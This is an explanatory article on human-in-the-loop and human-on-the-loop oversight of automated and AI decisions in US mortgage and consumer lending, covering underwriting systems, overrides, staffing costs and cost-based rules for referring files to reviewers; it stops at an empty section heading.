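# Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight of AI decisions in lending and housing finance

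## How is a loan application decided?

Lenders use statistical models and artificial intelligence (AI) to approve and price loans and to manage them during repayment. A person may have to act on each decision before it takes effect (a human in the loop), or the system's decision may stand unless a person monitoring it steps in (a human on the loop). Judging either arrangement requires knowing what the software does with an application and what is left for people to do. US home mortgages are a convenient example because the institutions behind most of them publish their rules on how this work is divided.

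Underwriting means judging whether to make a loan and on what terms. Much of that judgment depends on the default probability, the estimated chance that a borrower will fail to repay as agreed. If a model gives an applicant a default probability of 4 percent, it predicts that about four in every hundred borrowers with similar files will default, but it can't identify which ones.

### From inquiry to decision

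Suppose a hospital technician wants to buy a $260,000 condominium with $26,000 down. She earns $6,000 a month and pays $400 of it toward a car and a student loan. The mortgage, with taxes and insurance, would cost her $1,900 a month. Three years ago surgery kept her off work for four months, and she stopped paying two credit cards.

An applicant first contacts a lender, or a broker who works with several. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) describes what usually happens next. A loan officer or an online algorithm looks at her credit score and the income and savings she reports, then recommends a loan program. Most US mortgages fall under one of three programs. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, buy "conforming" loans from lenders. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures loans, mainly for people with small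 down payments and lower credit scores, and the Department of Veterans Affairs guarantees loans to military families. Banks, credit unions and other institutions keep roughly another 20 percent of mortgages on their own books. Some people with low scores or little savings give up at this stage, so they are not counted in the statistics on refusals.

If the technician goes ahead, she files a formal application with pay stubs, tax returns and bank statements. The loan officer helps her assemble the papers but does not make the credit decision. The lender enters her data into an automated underwriting system, which scores the application for risk and eligibility and returns a recommendation. Her documents go to a separate underwriting department, where an underwriter makes the final decision.

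That underwriter has to determine whether the numbers in the system are true. If the pay stubs support an income of only $5,600 a month, her debts, including the new mortgage, take 41 percent of her income instead of 38. If the appraiser values the condominium at $245,000, the $234,000 loan would cover about 96 percent of the property's value instead of the 90 percent she and the lender had counted on. Fannie Mae's *B3-2-01, General Information on DU* (2021) requires lenders to correct such figures and run the file again.

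Software now does part of this checking too. Freddie Mac's *Loan Product Advisor FAQ* describes one tool that assesses income, assets and employment from third-party data, and another that lets lenders sell certain loans without a traditional appraisal. A lender that accepts the offer to skip the appraisal no longer has to vouch to Freddie Mac for the property's value. Freddie Mac offers neither tool on files that its system has marked as risky, so those files need the most checking by hand.

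### What the three systems take in and return

The most common system is Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter (DU). Freddie Mac's equivalent is Loan Product Advisor. The FHA has TOTAL, which HUD's *TOTAL Scorecard* describes as a scoring algorithm that lenders reach through other underwriting software, DU and Loan Product Advisor included. (HUD is the Department of Housing and Urban Development, of which the FHA is part.)

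Fannie Mae keeps DU's algorithm private but publishes its inputs, in Fannie Mae's *B3-2-03, Risk Factors Evaluated by DU* (2025). From the credit report, DU takes the age of the borrower's accounts, late payments, the share of available card credit in use, foreclosures and bankruptcies, and recent applications for credit. Timing matters: a payment that was 30 days late last month counts for more than one from several years ago. The other inputs describe the loan and the household. They include

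- the loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan divided by the property's value (90 percent for the technician);
- the debt-to-income ratio, which is monthly debt payments divided by monthly income (38 percent for her);
- liquid reserves, meaning the savings left after closing;
- the loan's purpose, its length, and whether its rate is fixed;
- the type of property and whether the borrower will live there.

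A strong point can offset a weak one. For example, large reserves may make up for a high debt ratio. DU can also find rent payments and cash flow in twelve months of bank data, though it uses them only in the borrower's favor. Loan Product Advisor and TOTAL work from similar factors. None of the three may use race, ethnicity, or a stand-in for either, such as a zip code.

A credit score matters less here than applicants tend to think. DU analyzes the credit report directly, and Fannie Mae's *B3-5.1-01, General Requirements for Credit Scores* (2026) sets no minimum score for DU files. A fixed-rate loan underwritten by a person generally needs a score of at least 620.

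| System | Favorable result | Other main results |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop Underwriter | Approve/Eligible | Approve/Ineligible (acceptable risk, but the loan fails Fannie Mae's eligibility rules); Refer with Caution |
| Loan Product Advisor | Accept | Caution |
| TOTAL | Accept | Refer |

The lender receives a set of messages along with the result. Some list documents to collect or conditions to meet, and others give the main reasons for an unfavorable result.

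Underwriters read files against written guidelines until the mid-1990s, when Freddie Mac introduced Loan Prospector, the forerunner of Loan Product Advisor, and Fannie Mae introduced DU. The FHA followed more slowly. Hoffberg and Reeder, in *The FHA TOTAL Mortgage Algorithm*, date HUD's involvement to 1997 and TOTAL's release to 2004. Shortly before that release, about 30 percent of FHA loans went through DU or Loan Prospector, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *HUD Finishes TOTAL Scorecard Marathon* (2003). Once an approved system had rated an FHA loan an acceptable risk, the underwriter no longer had to certify a personal review of the credit application, as HUD noted in its rulemaking for TOTAL. By 2018 and 2019, nearly 90 percent of the applications for ordinary 30-year fixed-rate loans that Bhutta and colleagues examined had gone through one of the three systems.

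### Overrides and overlays

None of these recommendations binds the lender. Fannie Mae requires lenders to use their own judgment and look for facts that DU did not have. For example, the lender must catch a foreclosure that appears in the credit report but that DU failed to detect, and determine whether the loan still complies. The FHA goes further and forbids lenders to accept or deny a loan on TOTAL's assessment alone. According to HUD training material, the lender must downgrade even an Accept to manual underwriting if the file contains information that cannot be entered into TOTAL.

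An override is a decision by a person that differs from the system's recommendation, in either direction. For example, an underwriter might reject an application the system approved because she can't confirm the applicant's job, or approve one the system marked down after hearing a convincing explanation of an old unpaid bill.

An overlay is a lender's own rule that is stricter than the automated system's standard. For instance, Freddie Mac lets lenders underwrite a Caution file by hand, but UHM's *Freddie Mac Standard Product Summary*, a mortgage lender's product sheet, requires an Accept and rules out manual underwriting. FCM TPO's *FHA Overlays* (2026) requires every borrower to have a credit score, although the FHA has a manual route for people without one. Lenders have a reason to be stricter than the institution that carries the risk, because they may have to buy a loan back or face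 a lawsuit if it goes bad and the file is found to break the rules.

Overlays and overrides are easy to confuse in data because an overlay can produce an override without anyone exercising judgment. For example, the system may approve an applicant whose score is below the lender's own minimum, which leads to an automatic refusal. In a study mainly about racial gaps in denials, Bhutta and colleagues found that lenders turned down every group of applicants more often than the systems did. Lenders were therefore stricter on balance than the software, but this is weak evidence about how well underwriters judge, since the extra refusals include overlays, failed verification and low appraisals as well as cases where an underwriter disagreed with the system.

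### When the system does not approve

After an unfavorable result, the lender often tries to correct or improve the application. Under Fannie Mae's *B3-2-07, Refer with Caution Recommendations* (2023), the lender should check the data for errors, look for relevant facts that DU never received, and resubmit the file if anything changes. Loan Product Advisor can also identify a change that might turn a Caution into an Accept. In a worked example in Freddie Mac's *Tips for Reviewing Caution Mortgages* (2024), that change is an additional $25,100 of down payment. The loan officer then has to find out whether the borrower has the money.

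If the result still stands, the remaining option is manual underwriting, in which a person weighs the file under written rules, without an automated approval. Freddie Mac's *Underwriting Reminders for Loan Product Advisor Caution Risk Class Mortgages* (2023) warns that a Caution strongly indicates too many combined risks, and that such a loan is unlikely to meet Freddie Mac's requirements. The guideline ratios are 28 percent of income for housing and 36 percent for all debts. Our technician is at 32 and 38, so the underwriter has to justify an approval in writing. If all debts exceed 45 percent of income, a written justification is not enough.

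The justification may rest on compensating factors, which are strengths that offset a weakness in the file. When an underwriter argues that a borrower can afford the payments, Freddie Mac does not let her cite a strength that Loan Product Advisor has already counted. She could cite verified income from a second job that the lender left out of the submission, or the savings from an energy-efficient home. Freddie Mac's restriction seems to me the most sensible rule in the procedure, since a person who re-weighs the system's inputs would count the same strength twice. For FHA loans, HUD's *Mortgagee Letter 2014-02* (2014) ties the maximum ratios to the borrower's credit score and specifies which compensating factors allow higher ratios. Lenders may not cite any compensating factors for borrowers with scores below 580.

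The technician's missed card payments appear on her credit report as hard information, which consists of facts that people can record as numbers and pass on without loss. Her $6,000 income is also hard information. Her reasons for missing the payments are soft information, which depends on context and is hard to reduce to a number.

Under Freddie Mac's rules, the length of time she must wait depends on that reason. If an isolated event beyond her control cut her income and left her unable to pay, the lender may treat it as an extenuating circumstance, and for debts like hers she needs 24 months of restored credit. Otherwise the lender must attribute the trouble to financial mismanagement, and the wait is 48 months. Three years have passed, so she has waited long enough only if the lender finds extenuating circumstances. For that, she has to write a statement, and the lender needs third-party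 documents that confirm it, perhaps a letter from her employer about the unpaid leave. Without those documents, the lender must conclude that she mismanaged her money, even if the underwriter believes her.

### A loan decided in seconds

An unsecured consumer loan needs little of this. Someone who wants $5,000 from an online lender enters a name, an address and an income. Software checks the applicant's identity, retrieves a credit report, estimates a default probability and compares it with the lender's cutoff. It may show an interest rate within seconds. There is no house to value, the lender usually doesn't have to satisfy Fannie Mae or the FHA, and the profit on a small loan wouldn't pay for much of an underwriter's time. In many cases no employee reads the application before the borrower has the money. Employees mostly see the applications that the system isn't allowed to decide and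 refers to them, for example when the name on the bank account doesn't match the name on the application.

### Two ways to be wrong

However the lender decides, it can make two kinds of mistake. A wrong approval is a loan to a borrower who then defaults. If the technician gets her mortgage and stops paying in the second year, the approval was wrong, even if the underwriter followed every rule. A wrong rejection is the refusal of a borrower who would have repaid. The lender makes this mistake if it turns the technician down over the old card debts when she would have paid every month for thirty years.

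Lenders can count wrong approvals, at least roughly. Hoffberg and Reeder looked at nearly 5.8 million loans that the FHA had approved through TOTAL since 2004 and found that about 450,000, or 7.8 percent, had ended badly. The true number of defaults must be higher, because they counted only loans that led to an insurance claim and met some further criteria. The scores had some predictive value. Under the second version of TOTAL, the lowest-scoring tenth of approved loans accounted for 30 percent of the bad outcomes, compared with the roughly 10 percent expected if the scores were useless. The other 70 percent came from borrowers with better scores.

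There is no such count for wrong rejections. Most applicants whom the FHA does not approve never take out an FHA loan, so the agency has no payment record to compare with its decision. Hoffberg and Reeder say that they could not do the analysis from FHA data alone. If the technician later buys with another lender's mortgage and pays on time, the FHA will have no record of it. Even that record would not prove that the rejection was wrong, because she might have fared differently on the loan she was refused.

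## What is the difference between a person in the loop and a person on the loop?

If a person in the loop does nothing, the loan application waits, but if a person on the loop does nothing, the system's decision stands. If the underwriter on the hospital technician's mortgage falls ill on Monday, the application is still waiting on Tuesday. If the analyst who watches an online lender's $5,000 loans falls ill, the software goes on lending and its mistakes go unchecked.

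Baum and Laux, in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), draw much the same distinction in terms of cause. According to *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), their taxonomy calls a person in the loop "constitutive" because the process can't produce an output without her. A person on the loop is "corrective" because she stands outside the chain that normally produces the decision but can prevent, change or override the result. On this account, only the person on the loop is overseeing the system. An underwriter who decides every file helps make the decision, so somebody else still has to check what she and the software produce together, even though lenders tend to present the person in the loop as the stronger safeguard.

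### Where the terms come from

The loop originally referred to combat, which US planners describe as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. In 2009 the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force UAS Flight Plan*, a long-range plan for drones, predicted that by 2047 technology would shrink this cycle to millionths or billionths of a second. People would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring certain decisions as the aircraft carried them out, with the power to immediately override the system or change its level of autonomy.

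Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, defined the terms in a way close to what lenders need. An in-the-loop weapon can use force only on a human command. An on-the-loop weapon can choose targets and fire while an operator who can override it watches, and an out-of-the-loop weapon acts without any human input. The terminology was unsettled even then, and a follow-up briefing by Human Rights Watch (2013) noted that the Defense Department's term "autonomous weapon system" covered weapons both with and without a human supervisor.

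One person can be in the loop for one decision and on the loop for another. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Keeping the Human Involved*, an Air Force colonel describes moving pilots "on the loop" so that each would command a fleet of small, largely autonomous aircraft instead of flying one. A human would still decide on airstrikes. A lender can split its decisions similarly. For example, an underwriter can approve each loan while software sets the interest rate.

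An expert group appointed by the European Commission brought the terms into civilian policy in its 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, which it turned into a self-assessment checklist in July 2020. The guidelines added a third term, "human in command", for the ability to oversee a system's overall activity, including its social and economic effects, and to decide when and how to use it. At a lender, the human in command would be the executive or committee that decides whether an AI may handle car loans at all and can withdraw it.

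The group defined human-in-the-loop oversight as the *capability* for a person to intervene in every decision cycle, which it thought was often neither possible nor desirable. This is looser than the definition used here, because a lender could count a person who can stop any loan as in the loop, even if every loan is issued without her review.

Later authors have used the terms even more broadly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces "human in the loop" to three traditions. In aviation the person prevents unintended harm, in autonomous weapons the person authorizes an action, and in machine learning the person's responses help train the model. Baum and Laux point out that computer scientists use the phrase even for an annotator who labels training examples. By that usage, an employee who labels old loans as good or bad would be in the loop even if they never decided an application.

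Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, tie the terms to risk instead, saying that people should be in the loop when the risk is medium or high and on the loop when it is low. This doesn't work as a definition, because a lender could let software decide very risky loans while a person merely watches, though it may be reasonable advice about which arrangement to choose. Their examples also show how easy the categories are to confuse. Their example of "human in command" is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects each of an AI's recommendations about a clinical trial, but that researcher is in the loop if nothing happens until the researcher acts.

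### Hard cases

Many lenders use a referral queue for the cases their software isn't allowed to decide. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), an interview study by a Berlin research institute, describes a version common in German banks. Software gives each application a traffic-light color. Green means approval, red means rejection, and yellow sends the file to a risk analyst, who makes the final decision.

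The analyst is in the loop for the yellow files. Front-desk staff can see the other applicants' credit scores but have no authority to change a green or red result. Unless another employee monitors those decisions and can reverse them, no human is in the loop or on it for those cases. Staff can sometimes bypass the automated result. One adviser said he had assumed that parents on parental leave could not get a mortgage, but when he asked, a caseworker told him to process the file manually, so the parents' chance of a mortgage depended on his asking.

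A queue like this also depends on the software to identify doubtful cases. Fox Rothschild's *12 Myths About Automated Decision Making Systems Per the EDPS* (2025), a law firm's summary of guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), lists reliable handover to a person as a myth, because most systems can't accurately detect their own limits. A forged pay stub showing a comfortable income makes a file look safer, so the software may never send it to the analyst.

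A clerk who approves every recommendation is in the loop because each loan needs her approval, but the lender would make the same loans if approval were automatic. The definition establishes a person's place in the process, not whether she exercises any judgment, and lenders' own documents may not show whether she does. The law firm DLA Piper warns that a governance document may describe a person as "in the loop" while the actual workflow gives her little time or information. The report by EDPS (2025) therefore deals with how organizations put oversight into practice, and the checklist that DLA Piper discusses covers whether operators have the authority to override, suspend or disregard the system's output.

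Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would drop the phrase "human in the loop" for most of the decision systems now in use. They argue that it implies safety without showing what the person does, much as "greenwashing" makes a product seem kind to the environment. They are right that the label alone is no evidence of safety, but it does establish whether the lender can make or refuse a loan with nobody present. A manager could learn more from the clerk's record of overrides. If she has agreed with the software 10,000 times in a row, the software may be very accurate, or she may have stopped checking its decisions.

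Appeals are harder to classify because the applicant has to start them. If software refuses a loan and the refusal stands unless the applicant asks for a review, nobody is in the loop for the refusal. The officer who hears the appeal is in the loop for the new decision, because the refusal can't change until she acts. The only mistakes she will see are wrongful refusals, since people don't appeal loans they were given. Applicants may appeal those refusals if they suspect an error and have the time to pursue it.

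An auditor who reads a weekly sample is on the loop in a weaker sense. If she examines 100 of the week's 5,000 decisions, she has a 2 percent chance of seeing any particular mistake, and by then the borrower may already have the money. She can rarely undo a wrong approval. If she has the authority, she can change the cutoff or suspend the model, which affects the following week's applications; otherwise she can only write reports. The authority to intervene puts her on the loop for the model, but not for most individual loans.

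The hardest case to notice is an AI that prepares the file for an underwriter, who then decides. Suppose an AI reads the technician's bank statements and records a one-time $300 housing payment as a monthly one. Her debt-to-income ratio rises from 38 to 43 percent, and the underwriter may refuse the loan because of a debt that doesn't exist.

AI models do make this sort of error. The Close's *New Mortgage AI Test Finds Errors, Raising Questions for Agents and Lenders* describes MortarBench, a test with 188 cases built from 47 questions about mortgage files. Models missed relevant transactions, mistook a personal loan for buy-now-pay-later debt, and labeled a one-time housing payment as recurring. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly the right answer in 77.1 percent of cases, and in 80.5 percent when the researchers added a method for handling the model's confidence. Newer models may do better,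 but a lender that relied on results like these would give its underwriters many wrong figures.

The underwriter here is in the loop for the approval but at most on the loop for the figures, because the AI's figures stand unless she opens the bank statements and corrects them. A lender that describes the whole process as "human in the loop" leaves out this weaker oversight of the figures, where the mistake happened.

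### What each design costs in people

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications a day and a proper review takes 20 minutes. Reviewing every file would take about 333 hours, which requires 42 people reviewing for eight hours each. If the software decides the clear cases and refers the other 15 percent, people review 150 files in 50 hours, and 7 reviewers are enough. The lender might also want somebody to check a random sample of 50 of the 850 decisions the software made.

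| Design | Files reviewed per day | Hours of review | Reviewers needed at 8 hours each | Reviewers needed at 6 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every file | 1,000 | 333 | 42 | 56 |
| Referred files only | 150 | 50 | 7 | 9 |
| Referred files plus 50 others | 200 | 67 | 9 | 12 |

The last column is more realistic, since people have breaks, meetings and phone calls. The table probably also understates the number of reviewers the referral designs need, because referred files are the difficult ones. If each took 40 minutes instead of 20, the lender would need 13 reviewers for the 150 files, even at eight hours a day. The saving in staff would still be large, and the Air Force wanted one pilot to command a fleet for the same reason.

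The designs fail in different ways. If ten of the 42 reviewers are away, about 230 applications wait until the next day, and an applicant may lose a house to a faster buyer. Under the referral design, most people get an answer immediately, but if the AI is wrong on 4 percent of the 850 files it decides alone each day, 34 mistakes take effect daily without anyone having read the files. A random check of 50 files would find about two of them, if the reviewer recognized every mistake.

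The same people bear the financial loss in either design. A wrong approval costs the lender, or whoever has bought or insured the loan, and the borrower can lose her home. A wrong rejection hurts the applicant most, while the lender misses out on a profit that never appears in its accounts. Under full review, an employee has at least had the chance to notice that an applicant was wrongly rejected.

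Who gets blamed for mistakes, however, depends on the design. A reviewer who signs every decision signs off on the AI's mistakes as well as her own. Kandikatla and Radeljić cite a concern from medicine that a person in the loop becomes a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for failures that began in an opaque system. A reviewer with 24 files to finish in a day has little time to find a subtle error in the AI's reading of a bank statement. When the software decides alone, there is no reviewer to blame, and responsibility falls more clearly on the managers who chose which files it could decide. Regulators will hold the lender responsible in both cases, even when a vendor built the model, according to Chrisman Commentary's *AI Is Already in Your Mortgage Company. Do You Know Where?* (2026), an industry column.

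### Where lenders put people in 2026

It is hard to say how far lenders have moved people out of the loop, partly because "AI" covers so many tools. *Examining Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Powered Mortgage Through the Lens of Federal Law*, a June 2026 Mortgage Bankers Association white paper prepared by the law firm Orrick, notes that some broad definitions include Desktop Underwriter, which lenders have used for decades. Chrisman Commentary lists uses of AI in document processing, fraud detection, marketing and loan servicing, and says many lenders use it without realizing it. Those lenders can't know which of their decisions wait for a person's approval.

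AI agents, a newer development, are software that carries out a series of tasks by itself, such as reading an application, noticing a missing document and asking the borrower for it. PYMNTS's *The Housing Market Hands More Decisions to AI* (2026) reports that agents now handle document review, credit scoring and risk assessment autonomously. Its main mortgage example is from the software vendor Tavant, whose servicing portal and agent, MAYA, support more than 400,000 borrowers and keep over 80 percent of routine servicing inquiries from reaching staff. A real estate professional can also have MAYA produce a pre-approval letter with one prompt.

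These figures suggest that the platform is in real use, but they come from the company selling it and mostly concern customer service. An inquiry counts as deflected when it doesn't reach an employee, even if the borrower got a wrong answer. A pre-approval letter isn't a final loan decision, because the lender still has to verify the file. None of this shows that an agent is approving mortgages without an underwriter.

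Other evidence points to slower adoption. *5 practices helping mortgage companies implement AI* (McNamara, 2026) reports a survey in which the typical mortgage company was well behind the average bank, insurer and financial technology firm in AI development. HIIG found that German banks still assess credit mainly with fixed if-then rules, and that some employees didn't know whether their system used rules or AI. Those employees would find it hard to judge when to distrust the system.

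US rules also keep a person's name on each mortgage. According to the white paper, as summarized in *MBA calls for unified AI rules in mortgage lending* (Kingsley, 2026), no federal law expressly requires a human loan officer to lead the process, but licensing law defines a loan originator as an "individual", and disclosure rules require the lender to name one. The association concludes that borrowers should receive the name of a human loan officer even if an AI does most of the work, but warns that this could deceive borrowers if the officer has never seen the file.

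To reduce that risk, the association suggests that the officer know the file, confirm the AI's key outputs, "and/or" be available to answer the borrower's questions. An officer whose confirmation the process requires is in the loop, but one who only answers questions is not, because the loan goes ahead whether or not the borrower asks any. *MBA white paper urges unified AI framework for mortgage lenders* (Wolak, 2026) reports that the white paper also recommends human-in-the-loop oversight, so a lender that follows it would have to decide which of these jobs that means. George Taylor, head of residential mortgage at M&T Bank, leaves the same question open when he says in WTOP's *No Broker, No Bank, No Problem* (2026) that "there needs to remain human involvement."

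Vendors are more specific about their designs. ICE Mortgage Technology's *The AI-native mortgage* promises that all sensitive actions in a process involving home equity credit lines will remain "human-authorized". That would put a person in the loop for those actions, although much depends on which ones the company considers sensitive. In *Why Mortgage's Regulatory Floor is an AI Moat*, Shivam (2026) proposes that agents first assist employees, then act under supervision, and finally act alone within set limits in lower-risk work. Shivam works for Tavant, a vendor, and the proposal is a recommendation that doesn't document what any lender has done.

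The middle stage is ambiguous. Suppose an agent drafts requests for missing pay stubs. An employee who must approve each request before it goes out is in the loop, while one who watches a dashboard as the agent sends them is on the loop. Both arrangements could be called "supervised". A mistaken request for a pay stub wastes a few minutes, but the stakes are much higher if the lender later lets the agent refuse applications without prior approval.

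Some mortgage companies are also hiring people to test AI agents and moving some supervisors into that work, according to Rishi Choudhary, chief executive of the AI vendor Kastle, in National Mortgage News' *Mortgage leaders discuss the future AI-powered workforce*. People who test an agent before release don't decide or monitor any borrower's application. If the lender uses their findings to decide which tasks the agent may perform, they share in what the EU's expert group called being in command.

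## When is a human review worth more than it costs?

A lender that can review only 150 of its 1,000 daily applications has to decide which 150 to review and whether those reviews are worth the reviewers' pay. Both decisions depend on the level of risk at which a loan stops being worth making.

### The break-even point

Suppose a lender gains g if a borrower repays, loses L if the borrower defaults, and earns nothing if it refuses the loan. If the probability of default is p, approving the loan earns (1 − p)g − pL on average, which is positive when p is below g/(g + L). If g is $4,000 and L is $36,000, the break-even probability is 4,000/40,000, or 10 percent.

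Doctors face the same choice when they decide whether to treat a patient who may not be ill, and *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) credits the formula to a 1980 medical article by Pauker and Kassirer. When a lender uses the formula, it counts only the lender's money. The harm to a borrower who loses her home, or to one who never gets a loan she would have repaid, does not affect the cutoff unless the lender adds it to L or g.

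Approving a batch of files with a score of 12 percent would lose an average of $800 per file, so software working alone refuses them all. This is the profitable decision even though 88 of every 100 applicants would have repaid.

Suppose 20 percent of these applicants have an explanation that a reviewer can verify, like the hospital technician's surgery, and only 6 percent of them default. The lender earns an average of $1,600 on each loan to this group. Of the other 80 percent of applicants, 13.5 percent default, and the lender loses an average of $1,400 on each loan to this group. The model's score is correct for the batch as a whole, but it can't separate the two groups.

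A perfect reviewer approves the first group and refuses the second. On 100 files she earns the lender 20 × $1,600 = $32,000, or $320 per file. If each review costs $60, the net gain is $260 per file. She sorts every explanation correctly, but 6 percent of the people she approves will still default.

Her mistakes are expensive because undeserving files outnumber deserving ones four to one. If she also approves 10 percent of the undeserving files, the gain falls from $260 to $148, and at about 23 percent it disappears. She would then be approving 39 of every 100 files, and about 9.6 percent of those loans would default. A manager who looked only at the approved loans would see a default rate below the break-even rate and might conclude that the reviews were paying off, even though the profit barely covered the cost of reviewing all 100 files.

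A reviewer can also miss good explanations. A reviewer who recognizes 80 percent of them and approves 10 percent of the undeserving files adds $84 per file.

The size of the loan matters as much as the reviewer's skill. If the gain and the loss were a tenth as large, the break-even would stay at 10 percent, but a perfect review would earn only $32 and still cost $60.

### Which files to refer

A reviewer can improve on the model by learning something that isn't in its data, or by drawing better conclusions from the same data. Either way, she adds value only if the lender's decision changes. If she discovers that an applicant with a score of 3 percent is even safer than the model predicted, the lender approves the loan as it would have anyway and has wasted $60 on the review.

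Shah and colleagues prove more generally that the value of consulting a person equals the average loss the lender would suffer by sticking with the model's decision after hearing her opinion. Consulting even a very knowledgeable person has no value if nothing she might say would change the best decision.

In a test of this idea, five radiologists each read chest X-rays for five conditions, which gave 25 combinations of reader and condition. When both kinds of mistake were treated as equally bad, radiologists who added more information to the model's prediction also tended to improve decisions more. When a false alarm was treated as five times as bad as a missed illness, the radiologist's reading did not improve decisions in 18 of the 25 combinations. The radiologists knew as much as before, but the cutoff for diagnosing an illness had risen to a level of certainty that few X-rays came near.

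The same reasoning shows which loan files a lender should refer. Suppose that at every score, 20 percent of applicants have an explanation that halves their risk, while the risk of the others is an eighth higher than their score. These are the proportions in the batch at 12 percent. A perfect reviewer would then add the following amounts:

| Model's score | Software's decision | Gain per file before the fee | Gain after the $60 fee |
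|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Approve | $0 | −$60 |
| 9% | Approve | $40 | −$20 |
| 10% | Either | $400 | $340 |
| 12% | Refuse | $320 | $260 |
| 15% | Refuse | $200 | $140 |
| 18% | Refuse | $80 | $20 |
| 25% | Refuse | $0 | −$60 |

Review is worth its cost when an applicant's risk is between about 9.1 and 18.5 percent. It would not change the decision at 5 percent, where even applicants without an explanation are safe enough to approve, or at 25 percent, where a good explanation halves the risk but still leaves it above the 10 percent break-even. The band extends further above the break-even than below it because a good explanation changes the risk much more than the lack of one does.

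For the less reliable reviewer, who recognizes 80 percent of the good explanations and approves 10 percent of the undeserving files, the band shrinks to between 9.3 and 13.2 percent. If a review cost more than $400, there would be no band, even for a perfect reviewer.

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for when a pattern recognition system should give no answer. Abstaining in this way became known as the reject option, which is unrelated to rejecting a loan. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes the rule out for two classes. If a mistake has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of c, the machine should abstain when the probability of either class is between c and 1 − c. If c is 0.2, that range is 20 to 80 percent.

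Chow's band is centered on 50 percent because both mistakes cost the same. In our example, a wrong approval costs nine times as much as a wrong rejection, so the break-even point is 10 percent. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) give a rule for unequal costs in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*. If the reviewer is never wrong, the machine should refer a case when its chance of error exceeds the review fee divided by the cost of that error.

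Applied to our loans, this rule would refer nearly every file, because it covers all scores between 0.17 and 98.5 percent. That would be the right policy if the reviewer could know whether each borrower would repay. Yu and colleagues tested their method on whether a river would be too warm for salmon on a given day, which an expert might be able to determine with a thermometer. An underwriter can confirm that surgery caused the missed payments, but not that the technician will pay for the next thirty years.

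The same assumption weakens some encouraging results on credit. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention...*, used records of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan. Referring the ambiguous cases to a reviewer reduced expected losses by 13.6 percent compared with the best automatic cutoff. Their basic calculation assumes the reviewer knows who will default. When they allowed for mistakes, referral still saved money as long as reviewers were wrong less than 18 percent of the time. About 22 percent of the customers defaulted, so a person who predicted that everyone would repay would be wrong that often. A reviewer would have to do better than that on the cases that were hardest for the model to predict.

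"Learning to defer" takes the reviewer's mistakes into account. As *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) explains, the system estimates the expected loss from its own decision and from the expert's, and defers when its own loss exceeds the expert's by more than the fee. Leaving out the expert's loss gives Chow's reject option. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train the model for a particular expert, so that it can adapt to her strengths. A lender could send self-employed applicants to an underwriter who reads business accounts well, even if those applicants' scores are no closer to the break-even than other applicants' scores. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), the system also chooses what information to buy for the expert, since a document that corrects one reviewer's mistake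 may be useless to another.

These refinements do not always beat a simple rule. Yu and colleagues compared Chow's rule with a method that estimated the chance of error from six kinds of signals. The more complicated method ranked cases by their risk of error slightly better, but its decisions cost 0.567 per day, against 0.416 for Chow's rule, where 1 is the price of one review. Shah and colleagues found a refinement that did slightly better than a simple rule. With equal costs and enough capacity to review 10 percent of the X-rays, picking those nearest the cutoff raised the share of correct decisions by 7.4 percentage points. The gain was 8.8 points when the selection also took into account how the radiologist was likely to change the prediction, but only 4.6 points when it picked the cases where the radiologist had the most information to add.

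If I ran a lender with seven reviewers, I would therefore start with the files nearest the break-even point and refine the selection later. Yu and colleagues also show that returns diminish when a lender reviews the most valuable files first, so an eighth reviewer would add less value than the seventh.

A band around the break-even works only if the scores are roughly right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors. A file unlike any the lender has seen could score 3 percent when the correct figure is 15. Yu and colleagues added a check that refers cases too far from the training data, but when they applied the system to ten other river stations, the check flagged every case. Reviewing every file may be sensible for a lender entering a new market, but a check that flags everything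 doesn't help seven reviewers choose among 1,000 files.

### Broken legs

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that gives a professor a high probability of going to the movies tonight. Someone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should clearly overrule the formula.

Meehl still thought that people who were free to make exceptions to a formula would make too many. A broken leg is rare, easy to verify, and nearly enough to settle the question by itself. Most of the reasons people give for departing from a formula are much weaker. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes Meehl's 1996 preface, which reports a later tally of 136 studies comparing human judgment with formulas. No more than 5 percent favored the human. This makes me doubt that many underwriters can beat a good model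 by re-weighing the same numbers. The tally is weaker evidence against overrides, because a person who does worse than a formula when working alone might still improve on it by correcting a few of its decisions.

The arithmetic supports Meehl's caution. Suppose only 5 percent of the files scored at 12 percent have a good explanation, instead of 20 percent, and those applicants still default at 6 percent. A perfect reviewer would then add just $20 per file after the fee. Approving about 2 percent of the undeserving files would erase that gain, compared with 23 percent when a fifth of the files had a good explanation. Reviewers need to be more skeptical when real exceptions are rarer, which a tired reviewer may not manage.

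The technician's surgery is a weaker reason to override the model than a broken leg. A hospital letter can prove the surgery happened, but some borrowers with equally good explanations will still default. If such explanations are common and predict repayment, the lender can record them in a standard field and add that field to the model, so that reviewers no longer need to make exceptions for them.

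### The missing repayment records

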